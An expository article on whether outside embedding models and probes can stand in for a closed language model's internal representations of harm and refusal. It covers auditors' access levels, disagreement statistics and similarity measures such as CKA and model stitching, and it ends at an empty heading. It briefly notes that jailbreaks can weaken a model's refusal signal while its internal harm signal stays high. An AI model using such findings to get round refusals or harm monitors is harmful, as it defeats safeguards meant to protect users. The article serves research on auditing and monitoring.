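# When outside embedding models can stand in for a target model's internal concepts

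## How models represent text, and what an outsider can read

A language model converts text into vectors (ordered lists of numbers), and everything it does afterwards, from answering a question to refusing one, follows from those vectors. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these models, have learned to read properties of a text from its vectors, such as whether a statement is true, a review is positive, or a request is harmful.

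Few people outside the company that developed a model have the access needed to read its internal vectors. A common substitute is to run the same text through a second model whose vectors are open to inspection and read those instead. The model of interest is the *target model*, and the second is an *outside encoder*. This method takes little compute, but it is much less clear what it reveals about the target, since the outside encoder computes its vectors from the text alone and has no connection to the target.

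### From text to hidden states

Most language models today are transformers, an architecture whose workings Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out in detail. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each token in a table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. Each layer adds two things to every token's vector. An attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector for "bank" can come to reflect a "river" earlier in the sentence. A feed-forward component then transforms each token's vector on its own. For one token at layer ℓ:

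h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

The vector h(ℓ) is the *hidden state* at that layer and token. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by a matrix to get a score for each token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. It picks the next token, appends it to the text, and starts again.

A 32-layer model produces 3,200 hidden states for a 100-token text, one per token at each layer, and each is several thousand numbers long. Anyone who refers to "the model's representation" of a text has therefore chosen a layer and a token. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used the last token of the text at a layer slightly less than halfway through the model. Across the three models they studied, that layer scored within 0.004 of the best layer on their measure of reading accuracy.

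The choice of token also matters because attention in these models runs only backwards, so no hidden state reflects a whole request until the model reaches the request's last token. The model produces the first word of its reply from a position a few formatting tokens later. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) examines hidden states at both positions, because a hidden state can mix a judgment of the request with a plan for what the model is about to do with it. Another model reading the same request may well reach a similar judgment, but it has no direct access to the plan.

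### Embedding models

An *embedding model* turns a whole text into one vector, and its makers train it to give texts with similar meanings nearby vectors. Search engines use such models to match queries to documents. Developers usually start with an existing language model, pool its token vectors into one, and then train the model on pairs of texts, according to the survey *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

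Two open models pool token vectors differently. Google's EmbeddingGemma 2, built from a Gemma 4 language model, uses attention in both directions, averages the last layer's token vectors, and projects the average to 768 numbers (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026, *EmbeddingGemma 2*). Alibaba's Qwen3 Embedding keeps the backwards-only attention. It appends an end-of-text marker to the input and uses the last layer's hidden state at that marker, which has 4,096 numbers in the largest version (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Qwen3 Embedding*).

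The training works by contrast. Each example has an anchor text, a positive text that belongs with it (the answer to a question, the abstract under a title) and several negatives that do not. Similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles. Writing s⁺ for the anchor's similarity to the positive, s⁻ for its similarity to a negative, and τ for a scaling constant, the standard loss is

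loss = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ)) ]

With τ = 0.1, a positive at similarity 0.8 and a single negative at 0.3, the fraction is 0.993 and the loss is about 0.007, so the model has almost nothing left to learn from this example. If the negative is at 0.7 instead, the loss rises to 0.31. The training signal therefore comes mostly from texts that look related but are not.

This is a different aim from a language model's. Predicting the next word rewards a model for keeping anything that bears on the continuation, including facts that the text never states. Contrastive training rewards keeping whatever shows which texts belong together. An embedding model inherits a good deal from the language model it started as, but its training does not depend on how a separate chat model would respond to the text. (EmbeddingGemma 2 does learn partly by imitating another model's vectors. That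 other model is a larger embedding model.)

The individual numbers in an embedding also don't correspond across models, so the third coordinate in one model is unrelated to the third coordinate in another. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) embedded the same texts with two models, GTR and Granite, and found an average cosine similarity of −0.03, as expected for unrelated vectors. Models may still arrange texts in similar patterns relative to one another, and some researchers think they converge on doing so.

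### Concept directions, probes and steering vectors

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts. Much of interpretability rests on the hypothesis that models encode concepts as directions in the space of hidden states. Barez et al. call this hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, but they list counterexamples in which a model spreads a concept over a curved surface or several interacting subspaces. Even when a direction works, the model may also encode the concept in other ways.

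The simplest way to find a *concept direction* is to subtract averages. Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, and two harmful requests gave (4, 1) and (6, 3) while two harmless ones gave (1, 2) and (3, 0). The harmful mean is (5, 2), the harmless mean is (2, 1), and the difference between them, (3, 1), is the direction.

To use it, we multiply matching coordinates and add the products. The first harmful request scores 3×4 + 1×1 = 13 and the second 21; the harmless ones score 5 and 9. The point halfway between the two means scores 12, which is a natural threshold. The result is a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's vectors. Researchers more often fit the weights by logistic regression, which also accounts for how spread out each group is, and sometimes they use a small neural network.

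A researcher can also use the same direction as a *steering vector*, adding it to the hidden states to change what the model does. Adding (3, 1) to the harmless state (1, 2) gives (4, 3), which scores 15 and lands on the harmful side. In a real model, the researcher must also check whether behaviour changes. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "unknown" on factual questions. The models declined to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on questions where they had been wrong and wavering, but only 2 to 5 points more often where they had been wrong and confident. The direction that best detects a concept is often not the best one for steering. Steering also requires changing the model's hidden states, so someone who can only send the model messages cannot do it.

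A probe can use one model's vectors to make predictions about another model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly. A *self-probe* reads the target's own hidden states, while an *external probe* reads an outside encoder's vectors for the same question. Both use the target's right and wrong answers as labels. They think of a hidden state as containing a public part, the features of the question that any model can pick up, and a private part, such as whether this model has recalled the fact. The external probe has access to the public part and whatever is private to the outside encoder, but not to what is private to the target.

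### Scoring a probe

The usual measure of a probe is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. For example, a probe might score four new requests along the direction (3, 1). The harmful requests, at (4, 2) and (3, 1), score 14 and 10. The harmless ones, at (2, 5) and (1, 3), score 11 and 6. The harmful request scores higher in three of the four possible harmful-harmless pairs (14 exceeds both 11 and 6, but 10 exceeds only 6), so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring averages 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

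AUROC measures only ranking, so a probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If 20 of 10,000 conversations are harmful, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 could catch 18 of them while flagging 5% of the harmless ones. That would be 499 false alarms, about 28 for every harmful conversation it caught.

### Three kinds of outsider

"External model" can mean at least three different things, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

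A general embedding model is the most detached, because it doesn't generate replies or refusals. But its training may have included examples labelled for harm. The survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues lists ToxicConversations, a set of comments labelled for toxicity, among the data that developers use to train embedding models. If such a model separates harmful from harmless text, this training could be part of the reason.

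Another chat model's hidden states are a richer source but harder to interpret. They may reflect facts that model has memorised or whether it is about to refuse, since developers usually train chat models to refuse certain requests. A probe on them can predict the target well simply because the two models tend to behave alike. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes TACIT, a system that runs records of AI agents at work through a small open model and reads that model's hidden states, never the agents'. On records from five other agents, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, TACIT beat the best purpose-built safety classifier by more than 24 points. This is good evidence that one model's hidden states can expose harm in another's transcript, but it is not evidence about GPT-4o's own hidden states.

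The last kind is the safety classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard 3, which developers train on examples labelled according to a list of hazards. It classifies text as safe or unsafe based on the policy behind those labels. A target model with a different policy can classify the same text differently, even if both models interpret it correctly.

Comparisons between these outside models are only as reliable as their controls. Mishra and colleagues trained their embedding classifiers on the same examples as their probes on the target's hidden states, so that only the vectors differed. They also used these examples for a *text baseline*, a classifier based only on which words and word pairs occur. If a probe cannot beat this baseline, its vectors have added nothing beyond what the vocabulary provides. Llama Guard 3 had been trained separately on other data, so a gap between it and a probe could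 come from the data as easily as from the representation.

### Who can see what

With *black-box access*, a person can send inputs to a model and see its outputs. With full or white-box access, they can also see the weights and hidden states. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a model's owner typically has white-box access, while an outside regulator called in after an incident typically has black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that third parties often get no more than black-box access to the most advanced systems, and only at the developer's discretion. If a model's weights can be downloaded, though, anyone with the hardware can read its hidden states.

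"Grey-box" access lies between the two, but the term is best avoided here because authors define it differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses it to mean access to logs, system prompts and records of tool use, without any model internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it for access that can include hidden states. An investigator who has hidden states may not need an outside encoder, but one who has only logs, prompts and tool records still does.

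### The auditor's problem

Suppose a regulator hires an auditor to examine a closed chat model. She has 2,000 transcripts, each containing a user's request and the model's reply. She can send the model new requests but cannot see its hidden states. She also has an open embedding model on her own computer. She wants to find out whether the closed model internally represents harmful requests as harmful, including those it answers.

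She labels each transcript as refused or answered. She embeds only the requests, because a reply that begins with an apology would reveal the outcome. Then she trains an external probe on 1,500 of the vectors and tests it on the other 500. Suppose the AUROC is 0.92.

Her probe predicts refusals well on requests like these. If the developer retrained the model to answer questions about picking locks, which it used to refuse, its hidden states for those questions would probably change, but their embeddings and the probe's scores would stay exactly the same. The probe's only information about this model comes from the refusal labels, which record what the model did, not what it computed. Her 0.92 might tell her something about how the closed model represents harm, or only that the requests it refuses are worded differently from the ones it answers.

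## What it takes for one model to stand in for another

The auditor's 0.92 supports some conclusions about the closed model and not others. There are at least four things someone might mean by saying that an outside encoder can stand in for a target:

1. *The text claim:* the outside encoder's vectors predict a property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful.
2. *The score claim:* they predict the target's internal score for that property, meaning the output of a probe on the target's own hidden states.
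3. *The decision claim:* they predict what the target does, even on texts where other models do something else.
4. *The control claim:* they show which change to the target's hidden states would alter its behaviour.

The auditor wanted to establish the score claim, but her refusal labels are evidence only about the decision claim. She has done only the easy half of testing that claim, since she doesn't know whether other models would have refused the same requests.

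The claims run from least to most demanding, but a more demanding claim doesn't always imply the less demanding ones. For example, a predictor could match a model's refusals exactly and still be bad at identifying harm if the model refuses the wrong things.

### Why one claim does not guarantee the next

One harmless request in Mishra and colleagues' test set asks for four synonyms for "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay. Llama Guard 3 correctly let it through. The researchers also ran Latent Guard, a monitor from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) that compares a model's hidden states with its averages for harmful and harmless requests. Latent Guard flagged the request when applied to Llama-3-8B at the request's last token, so Llama Guard 3's correct verdict on the text would have been a wrong prediction of the target's internal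 score. A second probe, which Mishra and colleagues had trained on more examples, did not flag the request at the same position in the same model. Anyone claiming that an outside model can predict the target's internal score therefore has to say which probe defines that score.

Llama-3-8B answered the request. Google's Gemma-3-12B refused it, although Latent Guard did not flag Gemma's hidden state at the request's last token. An outside encoder could have matched Latent Guard's score for that state perfectly and still mispredicted the refusal. Internal harm scores and refusals can also differ on harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) weaken the refusal signal while the internal harm score stays high, and that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely changes the harm score. After such training, a good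 stand-in for the harm score would still match it well but would be nearly useless for predicting refusals.

Predicting a model's decisions does not reveal what controls them either. In the post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao and colleagues describe extracting one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests. They then appended a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "No" or "Certainly". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". So two different internal changes can produce the same refusals. The result for the refusal direction is less clear, because that direction pushes the model towards words like "No" anyway, which could hide a change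 in its judgment.

Even a probe on the target's own hidden states can find a direction that has little effect on the model's behavior. In *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026), Walsh and Barkett used 756 pairs of prompts to build a direction for whether a gambler's or investor's gain or loss was settled or still on paper, which affects how much risk people take next. The direction separated the two cases on new prompts in Gemma 3 4B, but adding or subtracting it from the hidden states at several strengths left the median wager unchanged. Wagers were 84 Swiss francs larger for prompts that scored one standard deviation higher along this direction, but the difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer statistically significant once Walsh and Barkett controlled for features of the prompts such as topic and amount.

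In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into thousands of separate features, and ranked the features by their weight in the probe and, separately, by their influence on the model's True or False answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only by probe weight flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

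This helps explain the gap between detecting and steering, which Sadeghi and Becker found in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) describes a partial remedy. Restricting probes to directions with large effects on later computation improved steering by a median of 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

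Probes can also miss states that affect a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in vision models that count objects, swapping certain middle-layer states changed the model's count even though probes could recover little about the count from them.

### Public and private information

Ashuach and colleagues divide a hidden state into public and private parts, which helps show where an outside encoder will fall short. If a question asks for the mayor of a small town, the subject's obscurity is public, but whether the target has retained the mayor's name from training is private. With refusals, the topic and wording of a request are public, and the exact point at which the target's training makes it refuse is private.

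"Private" cannot mean that the information is missing from the text. A model computes its hidden states from the text by a fixed rule, and processing a signal cannot add information to it. For any property Y, this *data-processing inequality* gives

I(Y; hidden state) ≤ I(Y; text)

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) draws the consequence that a language model's vectors contain no more information about a linguistic property than the original sentence does. The same holds for the target's own success or refusal. If the target always picks its likeliest next token, as it did in both Ashuach's and Mishra's experiments, the text fully determines its reply.

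The rule that links inputs to labels is in the target's weights. An outsider without those weights has to infer the rule from labelled examples, which is hard when one example reveals little about another. For instance, whether the target knows one town's mayor reveals little about whether it knows the next town's. Private information is better understood as whatever a given kind of probe, trained on a given amount of data, cannot extract from the outside encoder's vectors.

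*Conditional probing* (2021) measures how much usable information a representation adds to a baseline, which here would be the outside encoder's vector. A researcher with access to both models would train one probe on that vector alone and another on that vector joined to the target's hidden state. If the second probe predicts the target's behaviour no better, the hidden state has added nothing usable. More labels can change the result, because a larger sample of refusals may be enough for a probe to learn a boundary that 1,500 examples left unclear.

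### Why agreement misleads

An external probe can also do well for a reason unrelated to the target's hidden states. Suppose two models get the same result, right or wrong, on 80% of questions. A perfect predictor of the first model's results will be right about the second model 80% of the time, without using any data from that model. It will be wrong on the other 20% of questions, because the two models' results differ there.

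These numbers are realistic. The three chat models that Ashuach and colleagues compared, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. An external probe on one of them can therefore use that model's private signal about its own success to make a decent guess about the target's.

Some agreement is inevitable. If two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ succeed independently of each other, they agree at a rate of

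p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

which is 68% when both are right 80% of the time. *Error consistency*, the measure that *Beyond accuracy* (2020) uses to compare image classifiers with people, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could be, so observed agreement of 80% gives (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. The correction has limits. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that the measure cannot be high when the two accuracies are very different, and that it is undefined when both are perfect.

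Language models agree well beyond this baseline, even in their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one four-option test set, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. If this pattern holds as models improve, ordinary test sets will become worse at distinguishing a probe that has information about the target from one that has information about models in general.

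Part of the excess agreement comes from some questions being harder than others. Suppose two models each answer 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones correctly, with half of the questions in each group and no other connection between the models. Their overall accuracy is 60%, so the formula predicts 52% agreement. But they agree on 82% of the easy questions and 58% of the hard ones, or 70% overall.

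In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) added question difficulty to the baseline. Much of the correlation between models that earlier studies had reported then disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own results. When they used only OpenAI's models, the difficulty estimates accounted for nearly all the similarity between those models, and the correlation returned as they added models from other companies. There is probably no neutral way to measure excess agreement between two models. This hardly matters for an auditor, since an external probe can exploit shared difficulty and shared training equally well.

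The remedy is to test on the *disagreement set*, the items on which two models behave differently. Ashuach and colleagues trained their probes on all the questions, then scored them only on those where the target and the outside model had opposite results. They did not retrain on those questions because the outside model's success there always means the target's failure. A retrained probe could predict the outside model's success, reverse the prediction, and appear to contain information about the target. On factual questions, this test showed an advantage for self-probes that the full test sets had mostly hidden.

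This test needs an outside model that attempts the task itself, which an embedding model does not.

### The disagreement statistic

Mishra and colleagues get round this by comparing two target models with each other. They take the prompts that exactly one of the two refuses and ask how well each model's score ranks that model's own refusals. For models A and B, the *disagreement statistic* is

Π = AUROC of A's score for A's refusals + AUROC of B's score for B's refusals − 1

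The table gives made-up scores for four such prompts. The shared score could come from an embedding classifier, which gives a prompt the same score no matter which target model receives it.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Shared score | Probe on A | Probe on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refuses | answers | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | refuses | answers | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | answers | refuses | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
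| 4 | answers | refuses | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

With the shared score, A's refusals (0.9 and 0.4) rank above its answered prompts (0.6 and 0.2) in three of four pairs, so its AUROC is 0.75. B refuses the other two prompts, which rank higher in only one of the four pairs, so its AUROC is 0.25. The statistic is 0.75 + 0.25 − 1 = 0. It is zero for any shared score, because every pair that raises A's AUROC lowers B's. With separate probes, A's refusals rank higher in all four pairs and B's in three, so the statistic is 1 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.75.

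Real values are much lower. Mishra and colleagues used each model's own probability of starting its reply with a typical refusal word as a reference score, and it reached only 0.45 on one test set and 0.49 on another. The refusal labels came from longer replies and were noisy, so even 0.4 means that a score follows its model's decisions closely.

They use the statistic to work out how much of a probe's score reflects the target's judgment of the request and how much reflects its plan to refuse:

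score = a × judgment + b × plan + noise

Accuracy at detecting harm cannot show whether a probe reads the harmfulness of a prompt or the model's plan to refuse it, because well-trained models mostly refuse harmful prompts. A clearly positive statistic shows that the plan contributes. A value near zero suggests that the probe reads something the models share, which an outside encoder might supply just as well. This evidence is limited, because any part of the plan common to all the models would also cancel out. The tested models disagreed on 115 to 317 prompts per pair, so their plans were at least far from identical.

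An embedding classifier trained on harm labels scores zero by construction, so it cannot support the decision claim. The auditor's probe differs because she trained it on the closed model's refusals. She could send the same 2,000 requests to a second chat model, train another probe on that model's refusals using the same embeddings, and compute the statistic for the two probes. If one model refuses questions about locks and the other refuses questions about drug doses, the probes will have different weights and the result may well be positive. That would be good evidence for the decision claim, and she needs only black-box access to get it. However, she would have learned the two models' refusal policies only from their outcomes, and she would have learned nothing about either model's hidden states.

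### When a correlation counts as a representation

Even if she got the hidden states and her external scores matched the target's internal ones on every prompt, a philosopher could object that neither set of scores shows that the target represents harm. Both might instead track violent vocabulary, or whatever developers tend to train models to refuse.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) traces this objection to Jerry Fodor's *disjunction problem*. A brain state that occurs when someone sees a dog may also occur when they see a horse in bad light. Correlation alone cannot settle whether the state represents "dog" and was wrong in the case of the horse, or represents "dog or horse in bad light" and was right both times.

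Some philosophers would accept a good probe as evidence of representation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a tradition in which to represent something is to carry information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. This view has difficulty explaining error. On Fred Dretske's strict account, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so, and if representing is just carrying information, no representation can be false.

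The most common reply is that a state's function fixes its content. On traditional versions of this view, the function comes from evolution, which is a problem for language models because they did not evolve. But Landau and Keren note that on Nicholas Shea's version, learning from feedback can also give a state its function. The state's content then depends on how the rest of the system uses it.

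Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for whether a pattern of hidden states represents a property. The pattern must carry *information* about the property, the model must *use* that information for its task, and *misrepresentation* must be possible. A successful probe establishes only the first. To test for use, a researcher edits the hidden state so that no plausible probe can recover the property as well as before, leaves other information intact, and checks whether the model's output gets worse.

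It is hard to erase one property from a model's hidden state without disturbing others. In Harding's example, a model chooses between "waves" and "wave" after "The man with the children". If erasing whether the nouns are singular or plural also damages the model's representation of the grammar, a wrong verb does not show that the model was using number. To test for misrepresentation, the researcher instead corrects the state and checks whether the output improves. If moving Gemma-3-12B's hidden state towards "harmless", and changing nothing else, led it to list the synonyms for "happy", that would suggest it had refused because it misrepresented the request as harmful.

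*Representation in large language models* (2025) sets nearly the same requirement for information and a closely related one for use, but drops misrepresentation as a criterion. On either account, use depends on what the target's later layers do with a state. An outside encoder doesn't contain those layers, so someone has to test for use by intervening on the target itself. A developer could test a harm direction this way once and publish the target's scores for that direction on a sample of prompts. An auditor could then train an external probe to estimate the scores on new requests. The estimates would be reliable only for requests like those in the sample, and only until the developer retrained the target.

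## Measures of similarity between models, and what they guarantee

Testing one concept at a time in every target is slow, so researchers often use a single number to judge whether a finding about one model carries over to another. They run a few thousand texts through both models and measure how similar the two sets of vectors are overall. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) reviews more than thirty such measures. But two models can score 0.99 on one of the most popular measures even if one of them doesn't represent harm at all.

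### Five common measures

Suppose we run the same n texts through Model A and Model B. We stack A's vectors as the rows of a matrix X and B's as the rows of a matrix Y, then subtract each column's average. Coordinates don't correspond across models, so comparing X and Y entry by entry would be pointless. Every similarity measure must therefore ignore some differences, such as a rotation applied to all of one model's vectors.

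*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) comes from neuroscience. For each model, we list the distance between every pair of texts, then check whether the two lists put the pairs in the same order:

RSA = rank correlation (distances in X, distances in Y)

With straight-line distances, the RSA score stays the same if we rotate, shift or uniformly rescale either model's vectors. The original version instead compared texts by the correlation between their vectors, which a rotation can change.

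*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks, also compares patterns of similarity between texts. It uses the sizes of the similarities and not just their order. The linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and the same changes leave it unaffected: rotations, shifts and uniform rescaling.

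*Procrustes distance* is what remains after we rotate one cloud of points onto the other as closely as possible:

d² = minimum over rotations Q of ‖XQ − Y‖²

Reflections count as rotations here. If we first scale X and Y each to size 1, d² ranges from 0 (a perfect match) to 2.

The *fit of a linear map* allows more than rotation. We look for the matrix B that best predicts Model B's vectors from Model A's, and compute the share of variance it explains:

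R² = 1 − (minimum over B of ‖Y − XB‖²) / ‖Y‖²

This measure has a direction, since A may predict B better than B predicts A. Reversibly stretching or skewing A's vectors doesn't change the result, because the fitted map can undo it, but stretching B's vectors does.

Kornblith and colleagues warned against allowing any linear map, because one can fit any target when the vectors have at least as many coordinates as there are texts. An auditor with 2,000 requests and 4,096-number embeddings could fit any set of hidden states perfectly, even random numbers. She would have to fit the map on some requests and score it on others, and probably restrict the size of its weights.

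*Mutual nearest neighbours* ignores most of the geometry. For each text, we find the k closest other texts in each model and see how many appear in both sets:

overlap = average over texts of |neighbours in A ∩ neighbours in B| / k

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the overlap depends only on which texts are neighbours, so the distances to them need not agree.

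These measures can give very different results for the same pair of models. Suppose Model A represents four requests as (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), where the first coordinate is harmfulness and the second is length. Model B represents the same two properties but gives harmfulness a quarter of the weight it has in Model A, so its vectors are (0.5, 1), (0.5, −1), (−0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1).

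| Measure | Changes that leave it the same | Question it answers | Result here |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | Rotation, shift, uniform rescaling | Do both models order pairs of texts by similarity in the same way? | 0.5 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, shift, uniform rescaling | Do the main patterns of similarity between texts match? | 0.47 |
| Procrustes distance (scaled) | Rotation, shift, uniform rescaling | How far apart are the texts after the best rotation? | d² = 0.4 |
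| Linear map, A to B | Any reversible linear change to A; rotation, shift, uniform rescaling of B | How much of B's variation can we compute from A? | 1 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (k = 1) | Anything that preserves each text's nearest neighbours | Are the same texts close together? | 0 |

Each request's nearest neighbour in Model A is the equally harmful request of a different length, while in Model B it is the request of the same length on the other side of the harm boundary. The neighbour overlap is therefore zero, even though a harm probe would work perfectly on either model. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) propose in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that real models differ partly in this way, assigning the same attributes to an object but weighting them differently.

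A low score is therefore weak evidence that an outside encoder lacks a concept, because the measure may not allow the transformation that would align the two models. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) compared 12,459 pairs of layers from image classifiers, and every pair scored as more similar when the measure allowed any linear map plus a shift than when it allowed only rotation and rescaling. High scores also need care. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that unrelated vectors can score well above zero on CKA when they have many dimensions and there are few texts.

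### Model stitching

Unlike these five measures, *model stitching* takes account of what a model does with its vectors. A researcher connects the early layers of one model, the sender, to the later layers of another, the receiver, through a small layer called the stitch. The researcher trains only the stitch, which is usually a linear map. If the combined model performs about as well as the receiver alone, the sender's vectors seem to contain the information the receiver's later layers need.

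Almudévar and Ortega put this in terms of usable information, the quantity on which conditional probing is based. They proved that the gap between the stitched model's loss and the receiver's own loss equals the usable information about the task that the receiver's vectors add to the sender's. This gap can be zero in one direction and large in the other, so two models can pass the test when the sender keeps more information than the receiver, yet fail when they swap roles. The two directions often gave quite different results in their experiments, so they recommend testing both.

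*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives a bound on a stitched model's error from kernel alignment, on which CKA is based. Almudévar and Ortega found that as similarity approached 1, stitched models almost always kept more than 95% of the receiver's accuracy. But stitching frequently worked even when similarity was low, because two models can share the information a task requires and differ in everything else.

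The main objection to stitching is that it can succeed even when the two models represent different information. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one model to recognise handwritten digits by shape and another to classify plain patches of colour, with one colour for each digit. They then stitched the colour model into the digit model and gave the combined model images that contained no digits. It reached 100% accuracy, compared with 99% for the digit model on its usual task. Stitching also succeeded when they replaced the colour model with random noise arranged in ten clusters.

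This can happen because the stitch only has to send each cluster to a place where the receiver outputs the right answer. It can send red to where the zeros usually are, green to where the ones are, and so on, so any ten well-separated clusters will work. Harm is an even easier case because it has only two clusters. An outside encoder that detected only violent vocabulary could be stitched successfully into a target with a much subtler representation of harm, provided that violent vocabulary and harm went together in the test set.

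Training the stitch on the correct answers causes part of the trouble. According to *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), this can produce vectors unlike any that the receiver normally processes. It can even make a different layer score as more similar to a given layer than the given layer does to itself. The paper recommends *direct matching*, which trains the stitch to reproduce the receiver's own hidden states.

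Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, test whether the receiver relies on information that the sender discards. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's representation of the noise is almost exactly the same as its representation of the image. They then train the stitch on these artificial inputs to match the receiver's response to them. The stitch still works on ordinary images if the receiver responds to the artificial inputs as it does to the originals, but if the receiver relies on the discarded information, the stitch learns the wrong mapping and performs badly. This method helped to distinguish image classifiers that used different cues but that ordinary stitching had rated as similar.

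We could adapt this to language by finding pairs of requests that an outside encoder represents almost identically and checking whether the target does too. One request might ask how to pick a lock and the other how to pick a lock "on my own front door". If the target's hidden states separated such pairs along its harm direction, the encoder would be missing something the target represents, even if it did well on ordinary requests.

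### What a high score implies for one concept

Suppose Models A and B each represent a text by 100 uncorrelated features of equal variance. Ninety-nine of the features are the same in both models. The hundredth represents harm in Model A and is random noise in Model B.

If each feature has variance 1, XᵀX has n in all 100 places on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and so does YᵀY. YᵀX has n in only 99 places. Therefore

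CKA = 99n² / (10n × 10n) = 0.99

The two models also score as very similar on the other measures. A linear map from B to A explains 99% of the variance, and the squared Procrustes distance is 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 2. But a linear harm probe on Model B has an AUROC of 0.5, because nothing in B's vectors correlates with harm. The similarity scores would have been the same if B's vectors had encoded harm and lacked text length instead.

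Equal variance is a generous assumption. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, worked out what happens when features vary by different amounts and one of them turns to noise. Writing λ for a feature's variance,

CKA ≈ (sum of λ² over the intact features) / (sum of λ² over all features)

If harm has a tenth of the variance of each of the other features, losing it lowers CKA only to 0.9999. If harm has ten times their variance, losing it lowers CKA to 0.50. Normalised Bures similarity, which is closely related to Procrustes distance, gives small features more weight because it depends on each feature's variance λ, whereas CKA depends on λ². It would be 0.999 in the first case and 0.91 in the second.

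The same thing happens in real language models. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, took hidden states from the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, and deleted directions from them, starting with those of least variance. They compared the resulting change with the difference between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting points. Measured by CKA, the change was not that large until they had deleted 97% of the directions. By then, the accuracy of a probe for positive or negative sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63%, where chance was 50%. Procrustes distance did better, showing a change that large when about 85% of the directions were gone and accuracy was 70%.

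Cloos and colleagues started with random numbers and adjusted them to be as similar as possible to recordings from monkeys' brains. In one dataset, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the movement of some dots. Even when CKA was close to 1, a decoder identified the monkey's task less accurately from the artificial data than from the real recordings.

### Why an average says little about harm

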